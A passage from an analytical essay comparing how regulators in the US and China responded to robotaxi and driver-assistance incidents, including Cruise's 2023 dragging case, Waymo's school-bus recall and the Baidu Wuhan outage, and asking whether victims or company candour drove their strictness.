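The California DMV gave a harsher account in its *Order of Suspension* (2023). It wrote that the footage it saw on 3 October ended with the robotaxi's first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency, which Transport Topics reported was NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise and General Motors, concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but a forensic review could not establish which version the DMV saw. The firm did not interview the regulators.

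### The two grounds for the suspension

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on two separate grounds:

- **The car's behavior.** The DMV determined that the vehicles were not safe for public operation. It cited the attempt to pull over with a person underneath, which increased the risk of further injury and suggested that the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved.
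- **The company's disclosure.** The DMV found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to mention the second movement. This omission, it wrote, made it harder to evaluate the cars in time and so put the public at risk.

The California DMV did not cite the robotaxi's first impact with the woman as a reason for the suspension, even though the car had run over her. According to its public statement, it also let Cruise keep testing with a safety driver. A department acting purely on anger might have stopped those tests too. The restriction matched the fault the DMV had found, since a human at the wheel could have kept the car still.

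The dates suggest that the dragging and Cruise's silence about it mattered a great deal. By 3 October the DMV knew that a Cruise robotaxi had run over a pedestrian, but Cruise kept its permits for another three weeks. The department met the company again on 11, 13 and 16 October and received the full video on the 13th. If a seriously injured victim had been enough, the DMV could have acted on the first day. But it may just have needed time to investigate, and the dates can't show whether the dragging or the silence mattered more.

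The department's order doesn't separate them cleanly either. Its section on misrepresentation repeats the concern about how the cars respond to pedestrians. This is understandable, because the DMV depends on companies for data and can't judge a car's safety if the company leaves out the car's worst behavior. So disclosure is part of the evidence about future harm, and a careful regulator with no bias against machines would care about it.

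Robotaxis were already contentious in San Francisco. The city had asked the state utilities commission, which shares authority over them with the DMV, to impose safety requirements before letting them expand, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Cruise had also been in other publicized accidents recently, including a crash with a fire truck. Officials may therefore have been more willing to act than they would have been after a first incident.

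### The penalties and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

NHTSA opened a defect investigation, and a month after the crash Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. The later fines were for what Cruise had told officials, not for the injury.

| Measure against Cruise | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of California driverless permits | October 2023 | The car's movement after its first stop, and the failure to disclose it |
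| Civil penalty of $1.5 million from NHTSA | September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports |
| Criminal fine of $500,000 | November 2024 | A false report to NHTSA |

The NHTSA settlement also required Cruise to meet the agency every quarter and report regularly on its operations, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. NHTSA recorded in the settlement that Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four that lacked necessary details. The state utilities commission opened its own case over incomplete information. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million in that case and offered to pay $75,000.

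The criminal case concerned a written report. NHTSA had received the full video within hours of its briefing on 3 October, but the report Cruise submitted that afternoon left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California stated in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Under the three-year agreement, prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), that nobody at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators.

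The $2 million in fines was a small sum for a General Motors subsidiary, and the suspension did far more damage. Cruise soon halted its driverless cars across the country. Carscoops reported that nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and that the company cut 24% of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand in a crowded market.

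No regulator ordered that closure, so it shouldn't count as a measure of how strict the rules were. Officials meant the suspension to last only until Cruise corrected the faults. But a company that earns nothing in the meantime may not survive, and its owner may have other uses for the money. A suspension can therefore end a business even when officials intend it to be temporary.

### Dallas, August 2026

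Late on Friday 7 August 2026, a man left a convenience store in Dallas and stepped into Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk. An SUV hit him from behind and threw him about 30 feet into the opposite lane, where an empty Waymo was approaching.

The Waymo had been traveling at about 24 miles an hour. It detected the man from about 150 feet away, when he first entered the road, and began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. It was down to about 5 miles an hour by the time the SUV threw him into that lane, and he struck its left rear side. The Waymo stopped immediately. The man died in hospital. These details come from *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), which is based partly on Waymo's own figures.

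The SUV's driver stayed at the scene and cooperated. Police said nobody was at fault, although the SUV had reportedly been going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

No regulator appears to have acted against Waymo over the crash. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* gives the Dallas police's account and mentions no state or federal inquiry, and Alvarez mentions none four days later. Officials could have questioned Waymo without announcing it, or opened an inquiry afterwards, so these omissions are evidence only that nothing as swift and public as a suspension followed.

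NHTSA should at least have received a report under its crash-reporting order, which applies regardless of fault. In July 2026 a passenger car in Miami Beach hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. Waymo reported the crash under the order because the cyclist went to hospital, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

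Waymo had little goodwill in Dallas. Two months earlier, officials had released video of a deputy constable who had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). The death on Maple Avenue gave local officials a reason to turn against the company, if they wanted one.

### Why the death drew the milder response

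The San Francisco and Dallas crashes began in almost the same way. In each, a human driver hit a pedestrian at night, knocking them toward a robotaxi that had done nothing wrong up to that point.

| | San Francisco, 2023 | Dallas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact | Braked hard | Already slowing, to about 5 miles an hour |
| Contact | Ran over the woman | The man struck its left rear side |
| After the first stop | Dragged her about 20 feet | Stayed still |
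| What the company disclosed | Left out the dragging | Gave speeds, distances and the car's response |
| Outcome for the victim | Serious injuries | Death |
| Official response | Suspension, investigations, fines | Police found nobody at fault, and no known action by a regulator |

The death drew a much weaker response than the injury. It should have drawn at least as strong a response if officials were strict mainly because a particular person had been hurt. The difference is consistent with officials responding to what the car did and how honestly the company described it. Alvarez summarizes a similar argument by the commentator Brad Templeton, who holds that Cruise was not at fault for the initial collision but that its handling of the aftermath contributed to its shutdown.

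A defender of the psychological explanation could reply that the man in Dallas was the SUV's victim, not the Waymo's. That is a fair reply about the blame asymmetry, but it means giving up the stronger claim that a machine's mere presence at a death is enough to bring a crackdown. Some evidence supported that claim. In experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues, people held the maker of an automated vehicle more liable even for a crash that was not its fault. Local headlines also drew attention to Waymo. Both FOX 4 and CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) named the robotaxi's brand but not the SUV's. Yet although Waymo's involvement made the crash salient, the company seems to have escaped any penalty.

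The two crashes differed more than their beginnings suggest, however. The Waymo detected the man from 150 feet away and had time to slow before the SUV hit him. The woman in San Francisco landed directly in front of the Cruise car, while the man in Dallas happened to hit the side of the Waymo near the back, so he did not end up under its front. Some of the difference in how the cars behaved was therefore luck. The Cruise car failed with a person underneath it, and the Dallas crash did not show whether a Waymo would stay still in that situation.

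Speed explains less than one might expect. The Cruise car dragged the woman at no more than 7 miles an hour, hardly faster than the Waymo was going when it made contact. The DMV objected to the Cruise car moving at any speed.

State law could account for part of the contrast. Texas did not pass a law until 2025 requiring companies to get state authorization for driverless service and letting officials suspend it, so Texas officials might have been slower to act than Californians even after identical conduct. But federal powers are the same in both states, and NHTSA opened a defect investigation after the San Francisco crash but is not known to have opened one after the Dallas crash.

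That federal contrast might instead reflect the year. By 2026 NHTSA had new leadership that was keen to clear the way for driverless cars. Officials and the public had also seen many more robotaxis, and Waymo had a long safety record. But regulators were still willing to act against Waymo once its cars repeated a dangerous mistake. The company's recall over construction zones came in 2026, and California barred its driverless cars from freeways three months after the Dallas crash.

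The effects of the car's conduct and the company's candor are harder to separate. Waymo had a strong reason to publish its data, because the data made its car look good, while Cruise had something embarrassing to leave out. Waymo had also seen what happened to Cruise after it withheld information, so it may have been open because of Cruise's example rather than because it was a better company. A clearer test would be a case in which a robotaxi drove badly and its company admitted it at once.

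Tempe comes closest to a case of bad conduct without dishonesty. Uber gave the NTSB its data and video, and Ducey's letter was about safety and did not accuse the company of concealment, yet Arizona suspended it. Bad conduct can therefore bring a severe response on its own. No case shows the reverse, where a company hides the facts of a crash that its car handled well.

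## Waymo in 2025 and 2026: a cat, a child and school buses

Uber, Cruise and Waymo had different safety records and dealt with different officials, which makes their crashes hard to compare. Waymo's own failures are easier to compare with one another. In the four months from late September 2025, its cars killed a popular cat, slightly injured a child and repeatedly drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone. The cat became famous abroad, but the school bus incidents led to the most persistent federal action.

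### KitKat

A cat called KitKat lived at Randa's Market, a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District, and neighbors knew him as the mayor of 16th Street. A driverless Waymo ran over him outside the shop shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025. Waymo confirmed this three days later and said the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

Footage from the shop's cameras contradicted that account. Mission Local (2025) reported that KitKat was under the car, near a front tire, for about 25 seconds before the car moved. A woman crouched by the tire and tried to get him out. She stepped back, and within seconds the car drove off and ran over him. Waymo later said it had left the woman out of its account because it did not want her to feel blamed.

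Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics center at George Mason University, told Mission Local that these cars can't see what is underneath them and don't remember that something went there. If she is right, KitKat's death revealed a danger to people too. Two years earlier, Cruise's software had failed to detect a woman under its car. KitKat's owner, Mike Zeidan, said, "That could have been a child in front."

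Neighbors built a memorial with photos, candles and flowers. The story reached Australian television news, and KQED described KitKat as the face of resistance to robotaxis and the technology industry. On 4 November Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission on the city's Board of Supervisors, introduced a resolution urging the state to let counties vote on whether they want driverless cars, according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025). Mission Local (2025) reported that leaders of the Teamsters union, which represents professional drivers, joined her at a press conference.

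Calls for local control began before the anger about the cat. In 2024, State Senator Dave Cortese proposed letting cities regulate robotaxis, but lawmakers withdrew his bill after a committee tried to gut it, according to KQED's *San Francisco Supervisor Calls for Robotaxi Reform After Waymo Kills Neighborhood Cat* (2025). Fielder hoped that giving the choice to a few dozen counties, rather than hundreds of cities, would answer critics who feared conflicting local rules.

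By the summer of 2026 the city still had no such power. San Francisco's mayor wrote a letter of complaint after a traffic breakdown on 4 July trapped public shuttles in gridlock, but KQED noted that he had little authority to set standards for the cars.

Another bill by Senator Dave Cortese, SB 1246, did pass the legislature, and his office announced that it was awaiting the governor's signature. It would require the remote workers who assist driverless cars to be in the United States and hold a California driver's license, with at least one worker for every three passenger vehicles, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). It would also set statewide standards for emergencies. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, justified it by pointing to cars that stall, obstruct traffic or interfere with emergency crews. Fielder was among the nine commissioners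 who voted for San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution No. 27-01* (2026), which supported the bill and sought amendments. The county vote she had asked for after KitKat died would have gone much further than statewide standards for stalled cars.

KitKat had the name, picture and story that charity experiments use to make a victim identifiable. He got far more publicity than most people killed or injured in car crashes, but it did not produce the rule his mourners wanted. His case is a weak test of how officials respond to victims, because he was a cat and the angriest politicians had no power over robotaxi permits. The California DMV did have that power, but the rule against misrepresenting safety information may not have applied, because Waymo gave its misleading account to the public and not, as Cruise had, to the department.

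### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a line of traffic near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She hurried across the street between two vehicles, into the path of an empty Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. These details are from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

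Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January. The agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). It is also examining how Waymo designs its cars to behave around schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits and what this car did after the impact.

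The speed limit may matter because the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. The car would have covered that distance in about two seconds. The NTSB has not published the car's speed in the slower zone.

Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The 14 mph estimate comes from Waymo's own model of how an attentive driver responds, which the company describes as peer-reviewed. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no speed at impact.

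Basic physics shows how much the claim depends on reaction time. A braking car's speed follows

*v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*

where *v*₀ is its speed before braking, *a* is how hard it brakes and *d* is how far it has traveled since the brakes took hold. If both drivers brake hard, at about 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 11 feet, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes about 4. A car doing 17 mph covers the difference in roughly a quarter of a second. Waymo's claim therefore amounts to saying that a human would have braked about a quarter of a second later than its software did. This is plausible, but a further tenth of a second either way would change the human's impact speed to about 12 or 16 mph.

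The comparison also assumes that the human was driving at 17 mph. A parent who had slowed to 12 mph because of the children could not have hit the girl at 14 mph, however slowly they reacted. But many real drivers are less attentive than the one in Waymo's model, and many drive faster near schools. Waymo's figure is evidence that its software reacts quickly, but NHTSA is mainly asking whether the car should have been going more slowly.

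Neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion. The NTSB wrote in its preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, that every aspect of the crash was still under investigation. Reuters mentioned the NHTSA investigation in a November report on Waymo but gave no outcome. California's DMV and Highway Patrol met with Waymo and reviewed the crash, KQED reported, but the cars kept running. An injured child outside a school might be the most sympathetic victim a robotaxi could have, so the psychological explanation would predict a severe response. Officials opened investigations quickly but did not restrict the fleet, though they might have restricted it if her injuries had been worse.

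The severity of an injury doesn't by itself determine how much attention officials pay. In November 2025 a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency workers lifted the car. He went to hospital with moderate injuries. Waymo said he had opened the door while the car was moving at 35 mph and tried to get out before it stopped. He was hurt more seriously than the girl in Santa Monica, yet KQED's account mentions no federal investigation of his case. One reason may be that his own conduct seemed to explain his injury, while her case raised a question about how every Waymo drives near schools.

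### How the cars came to pass school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around its front and along its side while students were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. It had one incident on file, which involved no crash or injury. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

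That inference was correct. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behavior to a software release dated 20 August. Its engineers had long ago designed the cars to avoid blocking buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus. The car then drove on to get out of the way. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

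By then, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were being picked up and dropped off. In an email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had agreed and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

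The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so it changed nothing about how the cars drove. But it put the defect on the federal record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the violations continued and that the district had counted 24 by 20 January. The NTSB opened its own investigation three days later, on the day of the Santa Monica crash.

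One of the later violations followed a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past, so this violation could have happened even if the software update worked as intended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

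Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED in January that Waymo was not entirely at fault in every case, and that a fleet can be patched as it learns, so it shouldn't repeat the same error. NHTSA's later findings suggest the second claim was too optimistic. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished its update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to the website Bot Mutiny (2026). NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply can both be true, since the violations after the update may have happened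 mostly in the winter, and not every violation leads to a citation.

### Why officials acted without a victim

Waymo's failures drew very different responses, which did not follow the amount of harm:

| Failure | Harm | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| KitKat | A cat's death | Calls for county control, which counties did not get |
| Santa Monica | Minor injuries to a child | Two federal investigations |
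| School buses | None | Two federal investigations, a recall and a recall query |
| Construction zones | None in the November 2026 incidents, by Waymo's account | A recall and a California ban on driverless freeway driving |

NHTSA's response to the school bus incidents was strict in how early it began and how long it lasted, but it did not suspend Waymo's service. NHTSA acted after a single incident without an injury and was still asking questions more than a year later. The agency's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asked for videos, software histories and an explanation of each decision, and warned of penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer. Waymo kept carrying passengers throughout, even during the school hours when Austin had asked it to stop.

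The principled explanation fits this well. NHTSA told Waymo that breaking school bus laws might increase the risk of crashes and injuries, and in one Austin incident the car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Each violation was also evidence about the whole fleet, whereas the five other drivers who passed the Austin bus revealed little about anyone else. The violations after the update were evidence that the remedy was incomplete, whether the fault lay in the software or in the remote workers' answers.

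It also helped that Texas already banned passing a stopped school bus and that Austin's buses already carried cameras to catch drivers who did it. The district could record violations and issue tickets without waiting for new rules. No similar system would have caught a robotaxi that was merely careless near a school. NHTSA can also act on a safety defect even if no one has been hurt.

Officials may still have pictured a child being run over. School bus laws exist to protect children, the Atlanta video showed students getting off, and Austin's officials wrote to Waymo about danger to their students. Someone who imagines a particular child being hit could feel much of the alarm a real victim would cause. This might explain why people found the violations more shocking than, for example, speeding slightly on an empty road.

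The construction zone incidents suggest that a strict response doesn't require an imagined child. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The people most obviously at risk were passengers and road workers. California later banned driverless freeway trips, a stricter step than anyone had taken over the school buses. The comparison isn't perfect, because California's DMV has permit powers that NHTSA lacks, and a freeway crash at full speed could easily kill someone.

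An explanation based on imagined children would also undermine the larger psychological argument. A child whom a robotaxi might hit next month is a statistical victim. If picturing such a child is enough to make officials strict, the absence of identifiable victims can't by itself explain loose rules for frontier models. The argument would then have to be that people can more easily imagine a child in front of a bus than the victims of an AI catastrophe, which is plausible but depends on how vivid the victims are rather than on whether anyone has been hurt yet.

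### News coverage and the real number of crashes

Vividness affects judgments of risk because of the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People often estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In ordinary English text, K is more common as the third letter of a word than as the first. Most participants in their study thought the opposite, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

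News coverage can distort risk judgments in the same way if it makes some dangers easier to recall. In a 1979 study of two American newspapers, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of how often each cause killed tended to follow the coverage. This correlation doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the mistakes, because editors may choose stories that their readers already find frightening.

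A similar study of robotaxis would compare the number of articles per crash for automated and human-driven cars with equally serious injuries, and then ask readers to estimate both crash rates. KitKat's case is only an anecdote, but several commenters on Mission Local's story noticed the imbalance and complained that pedestrian deaths caused by human drivers in San Francisco that fall had received much less attention. Others replied that a human would have noticed the woman by the tire. Fear of automated vehicles rose after the 2018 Uber and Tesla deaths, but that is only weak evidence that coverage changes attitudes.

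Roughly 40,000 people a year have died on American roads recently, or about 110 a day. Americans drive a little more than 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's latest figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes is based on more than 270 million miles. At the national average rate, only about three people would die over that distance, which is too few to compare death rates confidently. The national average also includes rural roads and high-speed highways, so it isn't a fair benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly in cities.

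Injuries are more common, so they give a clearer picture. In December 2025 Waymo claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Waymo calculated both figures itself, but even if its real advantage is considerably smaller, someone who judged robotaxis by the number of alarming stories would probably overestimate their danger.

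News coverage can also give regulators information they would otherwise lack. NHTSA recorded "Media Reports" as the reason for its school bus investigation and a mandatory crash report as the reason for the Santa Monica one. Its crash-reporting order doesn't cover a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anything, so the agency depends on journalists, school districts and the company to learn about such failures. The Atlanta story may have made the danger seem larger than it was, but it also helped uncover a real defect.

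A good overall crash rate can't show whether a fleet handles school buses properly. Waymo's own safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses and still decided to issue a recall. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let the agency calculate how often they fail to wait. But Bot Mutiny reported that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. The public can therefore count the violations in Austin and Atlanta but can't tell whether Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses more often than human drivers do.

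## China: a crash that killed three students and an outage that stranded passengers

Waymo's failures around school buses led to a recall although nobody was hurt, but the injury in Santa Monica was too minor for the two cases to contrast much. Two incidents in China differ far more in the harm they caused. In March 2025 three university students died in the crash of a Xiaomi car that had been under driver assistance seconds earlier. In March 2026 about a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, and police reported no injuries. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which approves car models for sale, took part in the national response to both.

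### The Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric sedan, hit a concrete barrier on a highway in Anhui province at more than 90 km/h (56 mph). All three people on board died. Sixth Tone's *China Tells Carmakers* (2025) cites preliminary reports that the car was in driver-assistance mode two seconds before the collision. At that speed a car covers about 50 meters in two seconds, so although the driver shared control with the system, she had very little time to use it.

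On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the ministry called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers. It told them to stop using the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025), which relied on a transcript that one attendee confirmed. The ministry also told them to standardize over-the-air software updates, according to Caixin's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025). Several companies rushed to revise their promotional materials for the Shanghai auto show the following week, and many scaled back or scrapped their smart-driving displays.

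The ministry's own summary, reproduced in SMM's *MIIT* (2025), describes a meeting about how to carry out a notice the ministry had issued on 25 February, a month before the crash, although the timing makes the meeting look like a reaction to the three deaths.

### Which rules came first

The February notice already covered most of what the press later reported as the response. It gave carmakers 48 hours to report any collision while driver assistance was on, or 24 hours if someone was hurt or killed. They needed a permit before sending out an update that changed a car's main technical parameters, and had to file other updates with the authorities first. These details come from CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, which adds that the notice relied on penalties in existing law rather than setting its own.

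The limits on advertising are even older. The ministry (工业和信息化部) published a draft of the notice, *关于进一步加强智能网联汽车准入、召回及软件在线升级管理的通知*, for comment in August 2024. The draft barred carmakers from using names or marketing terms that might suggest to consumers that driver assistance could be used as self-driving. The April meeting seems to have added a list of specific words.

Work on a binding technical standard also began before the crash, as early as March 2024, according to the official proposal cited in Bloomberg's *China drafts rules for driver assistance systems to boost safety*. The proposal opened for comment in June 2025.

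| Date | Step | Relation to the crash |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Draft notice on marketing, updates and accident reports | Seven months before |
| February 2025 | Final notice | One month before |
| April 2025 | Ministry instructs carmakers on advertising and updates | Applies the February notice, with specific banned words |
| June 2025 | Proposal for a mandatory driver-assistance standard | Work began by March 2024 |
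| August 2025 | Draft notice on driver monitoring, recalls and marketing | Extends the February notice |
| September 2025 | Xiaomi recalls about 117,000 SU7s to update their highway-assistance software | New |
| June 2026 | Approval of the mandatory standard | Work began by March 2024 |

The August 2025 draft is the rule most likely to have resulted from the crash. Zhao (2025), in *China drafts stricter safety rules for smart NEVs after Xiaomi crash*, links it to a series of accidents that included the SU7's. The 2024 draft had already asked for technology that detects when drivers stop paying attention. The new text, 市场监管总局、工业和信息化部's *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (2025), also forbade companies to let users switch the monitoring off. It provided for special investigations of cars whose monitoring was too weak, and these investigations could lead to a recall.

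The mandatory standard probably owes more to foreign rules than to the crash. The United Nations forum on vehicle regulations published a regulation on driver assistance in March 2024, the month work on the Chinese standard reportedly began, and the Chinese proposal aimed to match international norms where that was "reasonably feasible". Regulators approved the standard on 27 June 2026 and the ministry announced it on 2 July, to apply from 1 January 2027. 中国电子报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国标发布* (2026) reports the ministry's account of the contents, which include separate requirements for systems that keep to one lane, systems that handle several lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route. Carmakers must record data, train users and pass track tests, road tests and a document check. The ministry says the rules on detecting the driver's state are more detailed than the UN's.

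The deaths may still have made a difference. Draft rules often stall, and a ministry that had been moving slowly may have acted faster, or enforced the rules more strictly, once the public was angry. I expect a crash like this to matter most in that way.

But citing the advertising limits or the 2027 standard as new law prompted by the deaths of three known victims gets the order of events wrong.

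### The night the robotaxis stopped

On the evening of 31 March 2026, callers in Wuhan began telling police that driverless cars had stopped in the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the search company Baidu's robotaxi service and the largest in China. Estimates of how many stopped range from 80 to more than 100. They blocked lanes on the city's ring roads, and several drivers ran into the back of them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). One passenger spent nearly two hours stuck on an elevated road before traffic police came, because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought help.

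Other passengers got out more easily. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one who pressed the emergency button after ten minutes, reached customer service within seconds, opened the door and walked away. It also quotes the police notice, which gave a system fault as the probable cause and stated that passengers had got out safely and no one was injured. The notice was preliminary, and rear-end collisions can cause injuries that people notice only the next day, but the accounts that 凤凰网科技 and Bloomberg published months later mention no injury either.

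The cause is less clear. 凤凰网科技 reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety routine that stops a car where it is. Neither Baidu nor the government had published an explanation by late July, although Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to release its findings.

Baidu stopped taking orders across Wuhan the next day. On 14 April, two weeks after the outage, the industry, police and transport ministries ordered nationwide self-inspections "in light of recent safety events", according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026).

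### How solid the reported freeze is

Officials have announced the inspections but not the permit freeze, which Bloomberg reported on 29 April, citing people who were not authorized to speak publicly. Its story, which The Star ran as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, described a halt to new licenses for Level 4 vehicles, which need no human to step in. Under the reported freeze, companies could not add robotaxis, start a test project or enter another city. The three ministries did not answer Bloomberg's questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

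Later evidence makes the freeze likely but does not confirm it. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) cites Caixin's reporting that several robotaxi companies expanded more slowly after the outage. A freeze would explain the slowdown, but nervous city officials could also have caused it. Shenzhen loosened its own driverless-car law on 25 May, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026), so at least one city was preparing for growth while national officials were reportedly holding that growth back.

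The end of the freeze is better documented than its beginning, because companies announce the permits they win. Bloomberg's sources said in July that some cities had begun issuing permits again after an industry-wide review finished in late June (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). Momenta, which makes driving software, was among the first to get one, for Shenzhen. The permit covered only tests, and each city still had to do its own safety assessment (Tessier, *Robotaxis en Chine*, 2026). By late October, the carmaker Xpeng had a license to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou (China Economic Review, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, 2026). So if there was a national freeze, it lasted about three months and is over.

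Baidu waited longer to resume service in Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that users could book its cars again in three districts by early August, but some found that no car came. In November, city officials were still describing road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

### Why the outage cost companies more

Chinese officials responded about equally quickly to both events, meeting carmakers 18 days after the crash and officials from cities with robotaxis 14 days after the outage, but they imposed much tighter restrictions after the outage. After the crash, Xiaomi and its rivals had to change their advertising and accept closer checks on updates, but they kept selling cars with driver assistance. After the outage, Baidu could not run its service in an entire city for months, and its competitors reportedly lost permission to expand.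 If strictness depended mainly on identifiable victims, the crash should have led to the tighter restrictions, because it killed three people.

The blame asymmetry explains this case better than the identifiable victim effect does. In the experiments on shared control, people blamed the human supervisor more than the software when both had failed, and Chinese officials talked about driver assistance in a similar way. The day after the April meeting, the Ministry of Public Security warned that some drivers were sleeping, eating or using phones behind the wheel. That warning could not apply to the Wuhan outage, because the cars had no drivers.

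A concern about faults shared by a whole fleet would also explain the contrast, since a single failure had stopped about a hundred cars at once. This concern explains the action against Baidu better than it explains the freeze, which reportedly also covered Baidu's main competitors, Pony AI and WeRide, even though they don't run its software. Both companies kept their existing cars on the road, which officials probably wouldn't have allowed if they thought those cars were about to fail too. Perhaps officials suspected that every company relied too heavily on remote connections and wanted to check before allowing more cars on the streets.

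China's new mandatory standard for more automated cars fits that reading. The version that drafters completed on 16 June requires the software to handle a lost connection itself rather than leave the problem to remote staff, according to 凤凰网科技. TechNode reports that the final standard covers remote assistance and takes effect on 1 July 2027. But this standard, too, was well advanced before the outage could have influenced it. The public comment period closed on 13 April, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). It isn't clear whether the drafters added the rule on lost connections because of the Wuhan outage.

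SU7s also share software, which is why Xiaomi could recall so many of them for the same weakness. But halting driver assistance would have been more disruptive than halting Apollo Go's robotaxis. About 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have driver assistance, so a halt would have hit most of the country's car industry. Apollo Go had only hundreds of cars in Wuhan, and passengers could take an ordinary taxi instead.

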